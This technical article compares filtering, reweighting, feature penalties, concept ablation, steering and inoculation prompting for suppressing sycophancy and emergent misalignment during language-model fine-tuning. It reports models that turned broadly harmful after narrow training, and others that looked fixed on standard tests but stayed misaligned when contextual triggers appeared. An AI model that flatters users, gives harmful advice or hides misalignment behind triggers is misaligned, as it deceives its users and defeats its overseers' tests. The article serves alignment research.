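# When removing training data and penalizing internal features give the same result

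## What are the three methods, and what would count as the same result?

A language model learns its behavior from training text, which usually teaches more than the developers intend. For example, answers that people rated highly may be both correct and fawning. Developers who want to remove an unwanted behavior, or trait, while keeping the behavior they want have three broad options. Filtering deletes the examples that teach the trait. Reweighting keeps those examples but makes them count for less. A feature penalty leaves the data unchanged and adds a term to the training objective that grows when the model activates the internal features that carry the trait.

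Filtering and reweighting change the training data, while a feature penalty acts inside the network, so it is not obvious that they should give the same result. In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) argue that such methods are closely related. They group filtering, downweighting, corrections to the reward and interventions on activations as ways of "explaining away" a concept, so that the model gains nothing in training by learning it. Their argument treats the concepts in the data as statistically independent, but some, such as flattery and helpfulness, may well not be. Any claim that the methods are interchangeable must therefore state its conditions and define "the same result", which could mean at least three things.

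### Training, activations and detectors

A language model is a neural network, a long chain of arithmetic whose output depends on billions of adjustable numbers, the parameters, written together as θ. Given some text, it assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers take a model that already handles language and train it to imitate examples. Each training example is a prompt x with a response y, and the loss on example i measures how improbable the model finds the response:

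$$\ell_i(\theta) = \sum_{t} \log \frac{1}{P_t(\theta)}$$

Here P_t is the probability that the model gives to token t of the response, given the prompt and the response's earlier tokens.

The gradient ∇ℓ is the rate at which the loss changes with each parameter. A gradient step moves the parameters in the opposite direction to the gradient, θ ← θ − η∇ℓ, where η is a small step size. Training consists of many such steps, each on a small batch of examples.

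Preference training starts from pairs of responses to the same prompt, one chosen (y⁺) and one rejected (y⁻). The common method is direct preference optimization (DPO), whose loss on a pair is −log σ(βΔ), where σ is the function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, β is a constant, and

$$\Delta_\theta = g_\theta(y^+) - g_\theta(y^-), \qquad g_\theta(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y) - \log \pi_0(y)$$

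Here π_θ(y) is the probability that the model being trained gives to response y after the prompt, and π₀(y) is the probability given by a fixed copy made before this stage of training. So g measures how much training has raised or lowered the probability of y. Lowering the loss makes the chosen response more probable relative to the rejected one, compared with the starting model.

Between the input and the output, the network computes thousands of intermediate numbers, called activations, for each token at each layer. Researchers who look for concepts in these numbers seldom find one concept per number. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on model internals, that a single neuron often responds to several concepts that seem unrelated to a human. Researchers can instead look for a feature direction, which is a direction v in the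 space of activations, chosen so that the activation vector h extends further along v when the concept is present.

Bhalla and colleagues found such directions by having another model write responses to the same prompts with and without a trait, averaging the activations over each set, and subtracting one average from the other. Adding the resulting vector to a model's activations makes the trait more likely to appear in the output, so researchers call it a steering vector. How far an activation extends along this vector gives a score for the trait.

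Anything that yields such a score is a detector. A probe is a small classifier trained on labeled activations. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that splits activations into many thousands of features, each active on few inputs, and one of those features may track flattery. A judge model grades the text. Detectors can look very good on clean material. The sycophancy vector of Bhalla and colleagues scored 0.99 at separating flattering from neutral responses on 200 held-out prompts (1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance), but those responses were synthetic and written to differ only in flattery.

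### One objective, three changes

Suppose a developer has 1,000 worked answers to maths problems. The maths is right in all of them, but 300 also flatter the student. The developer wants the maths but not the flattery.

Bhalla and colleagues found similar cases in Dolci, a public dataset of about 260,000 preference pairs. For some physics questions, the chosen answer opens by praising the asker, while the rejected answer starts directly with the physics. After DPO on Dolci, the model praised users more on physics prompts, with a judge model's rating of this praise rising from 1.32 to 2.18 on a seven-point scale.

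All three methods are changes to a single objective:

$$L(\theta) = \sum_{i=1}^{1000} w_i\,\ell_i(\theta) + \lambda R(\theta)$$

Ordinary fine-tuning sets every weight w to 1 and λ to 0. Filtering sets w to 0 for the 300 flattering answers, which removes the maths in them along with the flattery. Developers can also filter single tokens, dropping the flattering sentences from the sum inside ℓ but keeping the derivation that follows. Reweighting allows any weight of 0 or more, so filtering is the special case in which every weight is 0 or 1. At w = 0.2, the 300 answers contribute roughly as much to the weighted sum as 60 of them would at full weight.

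A feature penalty leaves every weight at 1 and makes λ positive. R measures how strongly the model activates the flattery features as it processes the training text, and λ sets how heavily R counts in the total loss. All 300 flattering answers remain in the training data, so the imitation loss still falls when the model assigns them higher probability. The penalty counteracts this, and training reaches a compromise between the two.

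Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, give about the clearest working example. Their aim was to prevent emergent misalignment, broad harmful behavior that appears after fine-tuning on narrow bad examples. They picked a small set of SAE features that could both induce and repair the harmful behavior when they steered with them. During fine-tuning they compared each feature's activation z in the model in training with its activation in a frozen copy of the original model, on the same text. For features that rise with misalignment, the penalty is

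$$R(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_k \max\big(0,\; z_k^{\theta} - z_k^{\text{base}}\big)^2\Big]$$

with a mirror-image term for features that fall. If a feature stands at 3 in the original model and training pushes it to 5, the cost is 4. If training pulls it down to 2, there is no cost at all.

Other methods intervene in training without adding a loss term. These include preventative steering, concept ablation fine-tuning (CAFT) and inoculation prompting, which adds a request for the trait to the training prompt.

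### A live penalty and a frozen detector

The word "penalty" covers two mechanisms that behave very differently under gradient descent. In the feature penalty above, the activations come from the model in training, so R depends on θ and has a gradient. This is a live penalty, meaning that each step changes how the model processes the text. BLOCK-EM's penalty is also live, because its frozen copy only sets the level above which the penalty applies, and the gradient runs through the activations of the model in training.

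A frozen detector takes its activations from a fixed copy of the model, so training cannot change how it scores a given text. Suppose the developer runs one over the 1,000 maths answers and adds λ times each answer's score to the loss. A flattering answer that scores 0.9 before training still scores 0.9 after it. The penalty therefore adds a constant to the total loss, and because the gradient of a constant is zero, it has no effect on training. In supervised training on fixed text, a frozen detector can make a difference only through the example weights w. The developer can filter out answers that score above some threshold, or reweight the answers by making w a decreasing function of the score.

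DPO is a less obvious case. In experiments on refusal, Bhalla and colleagues scored every response once with a frozen detector, stored the scores s, and put the difference between the chosen and rejected scores inside the loss:

$$-\log \sigma\big(\beta\Delta_\theta + \lambda(s^+ - s^-)\big)$$

They call this reward shaping, and it does look like a penalty. The offset is a constant here too, but it sits inside σ, so it does not vanish when one takes the gradient:

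$$-\,\beta\,\sigma\big(-\beta\Delta_\theta - \lambda(s^+ - s^-)\big)\,\nabla\Delta_\theta$$

For any one pair, the offset changes the size of the update but not its direction, which is still ∇Δ. This form of reward shaping therefore reweights pairs, with a weight that changes during training. At the start of training, Δ is 0 and the σ factor is 0.5. If a pair with a flattering chosen answer has an offset of 2, the factor drops to about 0.12, so the pair's update is about a quarter as large. The factor is always positive, so an offset cannot completely remove a pair or train the model against it.

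Things change when the model writes its own text, as in reinforcement learning. The objective is now an average over responses that the model generates, of a reward r minus a detector's score:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[r(x,y) - \lambda s(x,y)\big]$$

The score of any particular response is still fixed. Training can change how often the model produces that response, so the frozen detector works as a real reward. *Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026) used this arrangement to train a 12-billion-parameter model to correct its own factual errors. Probes graded each correction from the activations of the original model, not those of the model being trained. The full system produced 58% fewer false claims, but only about 10 points of that reduction came from the trained model making fewer errors to begin with. The rest came from corrections at the time of use.

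The same flattery direction could serve in either role, and the choice matters. A live penalty on a fixed flattering answer can fall because the model comes to represent the answer differently, while the answer stays just as probable. A frozen detector leaves no such opening, since its score depends on the text alone. (It can still be wrong about the text.)

### Three senses of "the same result"

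The strictest local test is whether filtering and penalizing produce the same update. Two copies of the model start from identical parameters and are given the same data, and the two methods must move the parameters by the same amount in the same direction. In the maths example, this requires λ∇R to equal minus the summed gradient of the 300 flattering answers, so the penalty would have to cancel everything the model would learn from those answers, including the maths.

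The same final model is a claim about where training ends. Literal identity of the parameters is too much to ask, because two runs on the same data with different random seeds end up with different parameters. Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026), in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, set out the standard way around this, which is to compare distributions over models. Their subject is the removal of examples from a model after training, but the definition carries over. Let A be the model that results from training without the examples and B the model that the alternative method yields. The two methods match, to within ε and δ, if for every set M of possible models

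$$\Pr[A\in M] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[B\in M]+\delta$$

and the same holds with A and B exchanged. When ε and δ are both zero, nobody could tell from the parameters which method had produced the model.

The comparison also depends on which filtered model is used. Triantafillou and colleagues distinguish untraining, which removes the influence of particular examples, from unlearning, which removes the behavior those examples represent. If a detector catches 240 of the 300 flattering answers, the filtered model still trains on the other 60. The two goals coincide only when the deleted set contains every instance of the behavior. Even then, the filtered model may still flatter, because it may have learned to do so in earlier training or may generalize to flattery from other data.

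*On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* (2025) argues that low-compute methods that adjust a finished model cannot in general meet this standard, because the outcome depends on the order of the model's training stages. A penalty applied from the first training step is a different procedure, and the argument does not rule out that it could meet the standard.

The weakest standard is the same measured behavior, which two models meet if they score alike on the tests, for instance if both flatter in 5% of answers and both solve 80% of the problems. Most experiments can establish only this. If two methods give the same update at every step, from the same start and with the same random choices, they produce the same final model and therefore the same behavior. However, models that behave the same may still differ internally, and different updates can lead to the same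 final model.

### Why equal scores can hide different models

Emergent misalignment illustrates the difficulty, and several experiments that bear on these methods use it as their test case. Jan Betley and colleagues first found it when they fine-tuned GPT-4o only on insecure code. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, including advice that users electrocute themselves. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) recounts that models did not change in this way when trained on secure code or on insecure code with a benign educational framing, so flawed code alone was evidently not enough to cause the change.

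Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, define emergent misalignment by three conditions. Fine-tuning must increase misaligned behavior, the increase must appear on prompts and in content outside the training domain, and it must not merely reflect a loss of capability. A model trained on bad medical advice that only gives more bad medical advice does not qualify. This distinction makes the phenomenon useful for comparing training methods, because the narrow behavior can stand in for what the model should learn and its spread for the unwanted trait. As a strict test, Ustaomeroglu and Qu fine-tuned a model on 5,900 examples of incorrect financial advice and required it to keep giving that advice while staying harmless elsewhere.

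Emergent misalignment is usually measured by a single rate, the share of answers that a judge model marks as misaligned. Domingues and colleagues instead scored eight behaviors separately, including deception, sycophancy and dangerous content, across eight models and thirteen fine-tuning datasets. Models with nearly the same overall rate had very different scores on these behaviors, a difference that the single rate does not measure. But the comparison was across different models and datasets, with one training run for each combination, so it does not show that two methods applied to the same data would differ in this way.

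A test can also omit the inputs that would reveal a difference. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) examines three remedies: diluting the bad data with benign data, fine-tuning afterwards on examples of good conduct, and inoculation prompting. Each could appear to succeed on standard tests, but the treated models showed the same broad misalignment as untreated ones when the prompt contained certain contextual triggers. Standard tests alone might not distinguish such a model from one that was never trained on the bad data.

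Even two models that agreed on every input anyone could try might differ inside, because, as Barez and colleagues point out, identical input–output behavior can come from radically different computations. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) reports a small-scale example in which fine-tuning quickly suppressed a model's use of certain rules, while a linear probe could still recover those rules from its activations. Pulling the parameters back toward their original values during training delayed or prevented the loss of the internal representations, and pulling them toward zero hastened it. The suppression of the behavior was the same in both cases.

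## What does each method change in a single training step?

Every gradient step begins with two passes through the network. The forward pass computes the activations layer by layer and ends with the loss. The backward pass goes through the layers in reverse. At each layer, it computes how the loss would change if the activations there changed slightly, and it uses those values to compute the gradient for every parameter.

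### From the loss back to one layer

Suppose a developer has found a flattery direction v, of length 1, at a layer in the middle of the network. Write h for the activation vector at that layer on one token of training example i. The error signal is

$$\delta_i = -\frac{\partial \ell_i}{\partial h}$$

which is the direction in which a small change to h would lower the loss fastest. If δ has a positive component along v, the training text becomes more probable when the activations contain a little more flattery, and a gradient step will tend to move them that way. The methods leave different signals at this layer. Ablation, which projects v out of the activations during training, belongs in the comparison too.

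| Method | Error signal at the layer |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | δ |
| Filtering | 0 |
| Reweighting | wδ |
| Feature penalty, R = ½(v·h)² | δ − λ(v·h)v |
| Ablation | δ′ − (v·δ′)v |

Here δ′ is the error signal that the network produces once v is gone from its activations.

Reweighting changes the size of an example's training signal without changing its direction, and filtering reduces the signal to zero. A penalty changes the signal's direction by adding a push whose size depends on v·h, the amount of flattery the detector measures in the activations. That amount can differ from how much flattery the example would teach. For example, a plain answer to a student who is fishing for compliments might activate the flattery direction and incur the penalty, although imitating the answer would teach no flattery.

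The penalty that Ustaomeroglu and Qu used does not change the first training step. At that point the model in training is still identical to the frozen copy that sets the threshold, so the excess over that threshold is zero, and so is the gradient of its square. Filtering changes training from the first batch that would have contained a deleted example.

A penalty at a middle layer also has no direct effect on the layers above it. Those layers come later in the computation, so the derivative of h with respect to their parameters is zero. *Shifting the Gradient* (Grant, Gillioz and colleagues, 2026) uses this fact to relate activation gradients to parameter updates. Under a penalty, the upper layers, which turn an internal representation of flattery into flattering words, still learn from the flattering answers. Filtering an example removes its gradient from every layer.

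### When the two steps are identical

With every example kept and a penalty added, plain gradient descent moves the parameters by

$$-\eta\Big(\sum_i \nabla\ell_i + \lambda\nabla R\Big)$$

Deleting a set S of examples moves them by the same expression without the penalty and without the terms in S. Subtracting one from the other leaves the exact condition for an identical step:

$$\lambda\nabla R = -\sum_{i\in S}\nabla\ell_i$$

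If the penalty is meant to copy a reweighting instead, the right-hand side becomes −Σ(1 − wᵢ)∇ℓᵢ. This condition is hard to meet because it is one equation for each parameter, and the developer can adjust only a single number, λ. The left-hand side is zero for the layers above the penalized one, so the two steps can agree only if the deleted examples' gradients happen to sum to zero in all of those layers. There is no reason to expect that in a deep network, so an exact match is mainly useful in simple models, or as a standard for judging how far apart two steps are.

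A model with two parameters shows what the condition requires. The first parameter measures how much the model flatters, and the second measures how well it does maths. Each example's push on them is minus its gradient, written as a pair. A plain worked answer pushes by (0, 1) and a flattering answer with the same maths pushes by (1, 1), so together they push by (1, 2).

Deleting the flattering answer leaves (0, 1), which removes all of the flattery and half of the maths. Giving that answer half its weight leaves (0.5, 1.5). A penalty that exactly cancels the flattery adds (−1, 0) and leaves (0, 2), which keeps all of the maths. To reproduce the deletion, the penalty would have to add (−1, −1), which would also push against maths that the developer wants. If the flattering answer had taught only flattery, with a push of (1, 0), the total would have been (1, 1), and deletion and penalty would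 both have left (0, 1). In this model, whether the two methods agree depends on what else the deleted answer teaches.

Filtering by token can remove this difference. If the flattering sentences contribute the (1, 0) part of the push and the derivation contributes the (0, 1) part, dropping only the flattering sentences from the loss leaves (0, 2), the same as the penalty.

The penalty can go wrong in two ways that deletion can't. First, it can be too strong. At twice the strength, it leaves (−1, 2) and trains the model away from flattery. Weighting the answers between 0 and 1 couldn't do that here, since neither answer pushes against flattery. Second, the detector's direction may partly track something else, such as maths. Suppose the direction is (0.8, 0.6) and the penalty cancels everything along it. The total push of (1, 2) has a component of 2 along that direction, and removing it leaves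 (−0.6, 0.8). The model then learns less maths than if the developer had deleted the flattering answer.

Training code often averages the loss over a batch instead of summing it. The full batch then pushes the model by (0.5, 1), and the batch with one answer deleted pushes it by (0, 1), because the plain answer now makes up the whole average. Whether deletion reduces how much maths the model learns in this step depends on whether the loss is averaged or summed, and on whether the developer replaces the deleted answer with another example.

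### What Adam changes

Developers seldom train language models by plain gradient descent. Most use Adam or its variant AdamW, which keep a memory of past gradients. For each parameter, with g the current gradient, Adam maintains two running averages:

$$m_t = \beta_1 m_{t-1} + (1-\beta_1)\,g_t, \qquad s_t = \beta_2 s_{t-1} + (1-\beta_2)\,g_t^2$$

It then moves the parameter by −η m̂/(√ŝ + ε). The hats mean that both averages have been corrected for starting at zero, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The usual settings are β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.999. Dividing by √ŝ keeps a parameter whose gradients are usually large from moving much further than the others.

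If a penalty met the exact condition at every step, Adam would receive the same gradients as under deletion and would take the same steps. Otherwise, Adam's steps under the two methods can differ more or less than the gradients do. On the first step, m̂ equals g and √ŝ equals its absolute value, so every parameter moves by the same amount, and only the sign of its gradient matters. The last column of the table below shows a later step, after a long run of gradients of typical size (1, 2), and leaves out the running average m for simplicity.

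| Change to the two-answer batch | Plain gradient step | Adam, first step | Adam, later step |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 2) | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |
| Delete the flattering answer | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 0.5) |
| Halve its weight | (0.5, 1.5) | (1, 1) | (0.5, 0.75) |
| Penalty that cancels flattery | (0, 2) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |

On Adam's first step, deletion and penalty produce the same update although their gradients differ, and halving the weight has no effect. A filter that missed a little flattery and left a push of (0.01, 1) would also have no effect, since the first step would again be (1, 1). This is an extreme case, and training usually starts with a very small step size for other reasons. On later steps, the methods differ again. The running average m also delays the effect of filtering. If filtering begins in the middle of training, the first filtered step still carries 90% of the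 earlier flattery push, and after ten steps about a third remains.

A penalty's effect also depends on whether it enters through the loss or acts on the parameters directly. Loshchilov and Hutter (2017), in *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization*, studied a penalty on the squared size of the weights. Under plain gradient descent, adding this penalty to the loss has the same effect as shrinking every weight a little at each step. Under Adam, no penalty strength makes the two equal, because Adam divides the penalty's gradient by the same √ŝ as the rest of the gradient, so weights with large past gradients shrink less. Their penalty applies to weights, not features, but Adam divides the gradient of any term in the loss this way.

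Work on data attribution, which estimates how much each training example contributed to a model, indicates how large the effect is. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, point out that the standard formulas treat removing an example as a simple shift of the parameters. This is correct for plain gradient descent but not for AdamW, because the example also enters the denominator of AdamW's update. For GPT-2 at a typical step size, the rank correlation between the predicted effects and those of retraining without the example was 0.43 with the plain formula and 0.83 with one that followed AdamW's update rule. Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *In-Run Data Shapley for Adam Optimizer*, valued the same examples under plain gradient descent and under Adam, and found almost no correlation between the two sets of values (0.06). An argument that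 two methods agree under plain gradient descent is therefore weak evidence that they agree for a model trained with Adam.

### Ablation changes both passes

Ablation changes the forward pass during the training step, unlike filtering, reweighting and penalties. *Steering Out-of-Distribution Generalization with Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning* (kh4dien, Casademunt and colleagues, 2025) presents an ablation method, CAFT, for developers who cannot fix the training data, for instance because no test reveals the unwanted behavior in advance.

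CAFT has three steps. The researchers first look for directions that carry the unwanted concept. They either take features from a sparse autoencoder or use principal component analysis (PCA), which here finds the main axes along which the activations of an ordinarily fine-tuned model differ from those of the original. They read the texts that score highest and lowest on each candidate and keep the directions that look related to the trait, such as one that responds to text about violence or illegal activity. Then they fine-tune the original model again on the unmodified data, replacing h at the chosen layers with

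$$\tilde h = h - (v\cdot h)\,v$$

so that nothing further up the network can use the component along v. Finally they take the projection away and run the model as normal.

CAFT reduced emergent misalignment in models trained on insecure code. With PCA directions, the rate of misaligned answers fell 18-fold in a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model and sixfold in a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model, and both could still write insecure code. Training on fewer examples did not explain the result, since CAFT models were much less misaligned than models trained that way at the same level of code vulnerability. Ablating random directions also worked less well than CAFT.

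Two further tasks had a misleading cue in every training example, so no filter could have separated good examples from bad. In one, the model had to choose the grammatically correct pronoun, and in training the correct pronoun always matched the gender stereotype of a profession. When the researchers reversed the cue at test time, ordinary models failed, but CAFT raised accuracy from near 0% to near 100% in some settings. CAFT did not help where the researchers could not find separate directions for two closely related grammatical concepts.

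By the chain rule, the projection that removes v from the activations also removes it from the error signal during backpropagation. In the two-parameter model, this would set the flattery part of every push to zero and leave (0, 2), as a perfectly tuned penalty would, but with no λ to choose. But the error signal comes from a network whose activations have changed, and that change may cause part of the method's effect.

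Critics of CAFT raised just this possibility. Zero is an arbitrary level for an activation, and if a model normally sits well below zero on a misalignment direction, setting the component to zero raises it. The operation then resembles preventative steering, which adds the trait's direction during training so that the model has less need to learn it. The numbers can be large. In a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that Grant and colleagues measured, the average projection on an "evil" direction was −22.9. Zeroing it would move the activations toward the trait about four times as far as undefended training on malicious data did. (They used a different model and direction from the CAFT experiments.)

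Casademunt tested the two effects separately in two models. One variant subtracted the projection from the activations but passed the error signal back unchanged. This worked almost as well as full CAFT in one model but did not reduce misalignment in the other. Another variant left the activations unchanged and removed only the component of the error signal along v. This recovered most of CAFT's effect in the model where the first variant had failed, but did not work in the other.

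A follow-up steering experiment helps explain the split. Casademunt used the average projection over the training data as a constant steering vector. Subtracting it, which is roughly what zeroing does, worked in the model where changing the activations had been enough. Adding it worked in the other model. Both needed the vector scaled up by a factor of three to five. So zeroing probably steered the first model toward misalignment during training, which protected it, and steered the other model away from misalignment. It is less clear why removing the gradient was enough in only one model. Casademunt suggests that a model with v still in its activations can learn to read more from v in its later layers, or can use other misaligned directions. The first is possible under any intervention that changes only the error signal arriving at a middle layer.

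*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports a larger gap between intervening on activations and intervening on gradients. Nadaf extracted a small set of persona directions from an ordinary 14-billion-parameter model by having it process identical text under two descriptions of the speaker, one reckless and one cautious. Projecting these directions out of the activations throughout fine-tuning cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to 0.0%, while projecting out random directions left the rate at 27.5%. Projecting the persona directions out of the weight gradient, so that the matrices writing into the activations could not change along them, had no effect (26.6% against 26.7%). The weight-gradient runs trained fewer of the network's matrices, so the comparison is imperfect, but it suggests that blocking the most obvious way for weights to write a direction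 is a poor substitute for removing the direction from the activations.

Nadaf's projection, unlike CAFT's, also removed the narrow behavior the model was meant to learn, with its score falling from 0.902 to 0.000. Part of that fall is built into the measure, which comes from the same alignment ratings as the main result. But the narrow behavior was reckless advice, which Nadaf notes may be part of the disposition that the projection removes. Insecure code seems easier to separate from misalignment. Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, projected out a single direction while fine-tuning a 32-billion-parameter model on insecure code. Misalignment was 2.0%, compared with 5.1% when they projected out a random direction, and the model wrote insecure code almost as often (8.0% compared with 10.4%).

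With any of these projections, the model may still learn the trait in some other way. Ustaomeroglu and Qu saw misalignment return during prolonged training with their penalty.

### Steering and inoculation are different operations

Preventative steering and inoculation prompting both supply the trait during training and leave it out afterwards. Preventative steering supplies it through the activations, while inoculation prompting uses the prompt. Grant and colleagues asked whether the two methods also change the gradient in the same way.

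Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was fine-tuned on 4,681 conversations in which the assistant gives malicious advice. Steering added an "evil" vector, multiplied by 2, at layer 20 of 28. Inoculation put one of three prompts asking for malice before the user's message. To compare the methods at similar strength, the experiment measured how much each interfered with a harmless habit, writing in capital letters, when the same data taught both the habit and malice. At the chosen settings, the two defenses gave similar "evil" scores on a 100-point scale, 33.3 for steering and 31.6 for inoculation, compared with 91.7 with no defense.

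Before any training, the researchers measured the cosine similarity between the error signal at layer 20 and the evil vector. The cosine ranges from −1 to 1, and a positive value means that the training signal pushes the activations toward the trait. Averaged over tokens and 200 conversations, it was 0.0122 with no defense, 0.0145 with neutral prompts, 0.0023 with the inoculation prompts, and −0.0214 with the steering vector. All these values are small, but the negative sign under steering is fairly consistent. It also appeared for five of the other six traits tested on this model, and for "evil" on three other models. The exception was answering in Spanish, where the average stayed positive at the steering strength used, although steering still kept the model from learning the habit.

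Adding a trait to the activations can make the gradient push against it, if the addition overshoots the level that best fits the text. Suppose a single number a measures the level of malice in the activations and the loss is ½(1 − a)², so the text fits best at a = 1. The push on a is 1 − a. At a = 0, the push is 1. If steering then adds 2, the push becomes −1, because the activations now contain more malice than the text does. If a prompt instead brings the model to a = 1, there is no push.

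The measured losses are consistent with this explanation. Steering lowered the loss on the malicious text only at low strengths, and the loss was lowest near the strength where the cosine changed sign. At the strength used in the main experiment, the loss was higher than with no defense (3.97 versus 3.70), while the inoculation prompts lowered it to 3.36.

By the same arithmetic, steering away from a trait during training should backfire, since at a = −1 the push grows to 2. Drake and Eberstadt found this when they fine-tuned models on bad medical advice. Subtracting the misalignment direction raised misaligned answers from 24% to 50% in a 7-billion-parameter model and from 19% to 28% in a 32-billion-parameter one. Subtracting random directions caused no increase. Subtraction adds pressure to learn the trait and a penalty does not, though both can look like ways of "turning the feature down".

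To test whether the push along the evil vector matters, Grant and colleagues altered the error signal directly, at every layer and token, for one pass through the data. With no other defense, forcing the signal's component along the vector to point away from the trait cut the evil score from 90.0 to 0.5. Forcing it toward the trait on harmless data produced a score of 97.7, although the answers became much less coherent. Setting the component to zero left the score almost unchanged, at 89.6. In the two-parameter model, removing the flattery part of the push removes the flattery, but in a real network the remaining directions were enough to teach the trait.

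Zeroing the component weakened steering, whose score rose from 23.6 to 43.2, but barely changed inoculation's score (1.2 before, 1.1 after). Inoculation must therefore work mainly through other parts of the gradient. Its change to the error signal is also more spread out, with a single direction accounting for 39% of the change's squared size, compared with 65% for steering.

Grant and colleagues also tried to reproduce inoculation with steering. They recorded how the inoculation prompts shifted the average activations at every layer, then trained without the prompts, using those shifts as steering vectors. This gave similar protection to inoculation, with a score of 13.0, but the gradients were clearly different. The error signal had an average cosine similarity of 0.43 with inoculation's, lower than the 0.67 for training with no defense. Adding the full shift at every layer may be too much,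 since each addition carries through to later layers, so a more careful imitation might match inoculation's error signal more closely.

The finished models' activations also differed. Without the prompts and vectors used in training, the inoculated model's activations lay slightly further toward "evil" than the original model's (by 2.2), and the steered model's lay much further away from it (by 7.0). These directions agree with the signs of the gradients, but an error signal at one layer only roughly predicts how the activations will move. Each step changes parameters that all tokens share, so the activation on one token also responds to the error signals on the others. When Grant and colleagues took single steps of plain gradient descent and measured the activations again, steering had turned the movement away from the evil vector in every conversation at layer 20, and inoculation had done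 so in 93% of them.

These measurements also describe the start of training better than its end. Over the steered run, the cosine measured with the vector weakened from −0.0226 to −0.0040. Without the vector, it rose from 0.0122 in the original model to 0.0308 in the trained one. The steered model was less evil than an undefended one, but if it had trained for another step on the same data without the vector, the error signal would have pointed more directly toward the trait than it did in the original model.

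## In which simple models can the equivalence be proved?

Trained models are harder to compare than single training steps, because no formula gives a neural network's final parameters from its training data. Linear regression has such a formula, based on a few averages over the data, so one can calculate exactly which parameters filtering, reweighting and a penalty each produce.

### One wanted feature and one unwanted feature

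Suppose a small model predicts whether raters will approve an answer to a maths question. The label y is +1 if they approved and −1 if they did not. The feature c is +1 for correct maths and −1 for wrong maths, and s is +1 for a flattering answer and −1 for a plain one. The developer wants the model to use c and ignore s. In the 1,000 training examples, c matches the label 80% of the time and s matches it 90% of the time. The two features are independent given the label.

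The model predicts f = w_c c + w_s s, with no intercept, and training minimizes the average of (y − f)². The solution depends on three averages. The average of cy is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, the average of sy is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, and the average of cs is 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48. Setting the derivatives to zero gives

$$w_c + 0.48\,w_s = 0.6, \qquad 0.48\,w_c + w_s = 0.8$$

and the solution is about 0.28 on c and 0.67 on s. The model relies on flattery more than twice as heavily as on correctness.

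A simple counterpart of a feature penalty here is λw_s². Since s² is always 1, this equals λ times the average square of w_s s, the amount that flattery contributes to the prediction. Adding the penalty changes the second equation to 0.48w_c + (1 + λ)w_s = 0.8 and leaves the first unchanged. As λ grows without limit, w_s goes to 0 and the first equation gives w_c = 0.60.

Filtering the data gives the same solution. The feature s agrees with the label in 900 examples and disagrees in 100. If the developer deletes 800 of the 900 at random, s agrees with the label in half of the remaining examples, so the average of sy is 0. In expectation, the average of cy is still 0.6, because c is equally reliable in both groups, and the average of cs falls to 0. The equations then reduce to w_c = 0.60 and w_s = 0. Keeping all 900 examples but weighting each by one ninth produces the same averages and the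 same solution.

The three solutions differ in precision. The effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², is the number of equally weighted examples that would be as informative as the unequally weighted ones. For the one-ninth weighting, it is 200²/(900/81 + 100) = 360.

| Method | Weights on (c, s) | Effective sample size | Standard error of the weight on c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlimited penalty on s | (0.60, 0) | 1,000 | 0.025 |
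| Delete 800 of the 900 | (0.60, 0) | 200 | 0.057 |
| Weight the 900 by one ninth | (0.60, 0) | 360 | 0.042 |

To match the penalty's precision, a developer who filters would have to start with 5,000 examples.

### Partial strength and leftover correlation

The two methods agree only at full strength. Suppose the developer tolerates some flattery and stops when the weight on s is 0.30. A penalty with λ of about 0.94 gives that weight and leaves 0.46 on c. Weighting the 900 examples by about 0.28 also leaves 0.30 on s, but it puts 0.52 on c.

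The gap follows from the first equation, which sets w_c to 0.6 minus 0.30 times the average of cs in both cases. The penalty does not change the data, so that average stays at 0.48. Reweighting lowers it to 0.26, so s substitutes less for c. No value of λ gives the reweighted answer. Both paths run from (0.28, 0.67) to (0.60, 0), but they follow different curves in between. Two models with the same remaining flattery can therefore differ in how much maths they use.

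Even at full strength, the two methods can give different results. The calculation assumed that c and s are independent given the label, but real features often are not. Suppose c agrees with the label in 95% of the examples where s agrees and in 65% of those where s disagrees. After the developer deletes 800 of the 900, c agrees with the label in 80% of the remaining examples and s in 50%, as before, but the average of cs is now 0.3 and the correlation between c and s within each label is 0.375. Regression on this balanced data gives (0.66, −0.20), while an unlimited penalty on s in the same data still gives (0.60, 0).

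The negative weight arises because c and s are positively correlated, so c is more informative when the two differ. In the balanced data, raters approved 93% of the plain correct answers but only 73% of the flattering correct ones. Flattery alone no longer predicts approval after balancing, but it still helps in interpreting correctness. Filtering therefore trains the model slightly against flattery here. Deletion also made c look less reliable than it was. An unlimited penalty on the original 1,000 examples, where c agreed with the label 92% of the time, would have given (0.84, 0).

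The equivalence also depends on what the penalty targets. In the original independent example, a developer might want predictions that are uncorrelated with flattery, rather than a model that ignores s. The best model with uncorrelated predictions has weights (0.28, −0.13). Correct answers in this data flatter more often than wrong ones, so the model needs a negative weight on s to cancel the correlation introduced by c. Reweighting the 900 examples cannot reproduce this model. Giving each of them a weight of 0.07 brings the model's weight on s to −0.13 but leaves its weight on c at 0.58. If the developer only wants predictions to be uncorrelated with flattery among answers with the same label, the solution is again (0.60, 0), the same as balancing gives.

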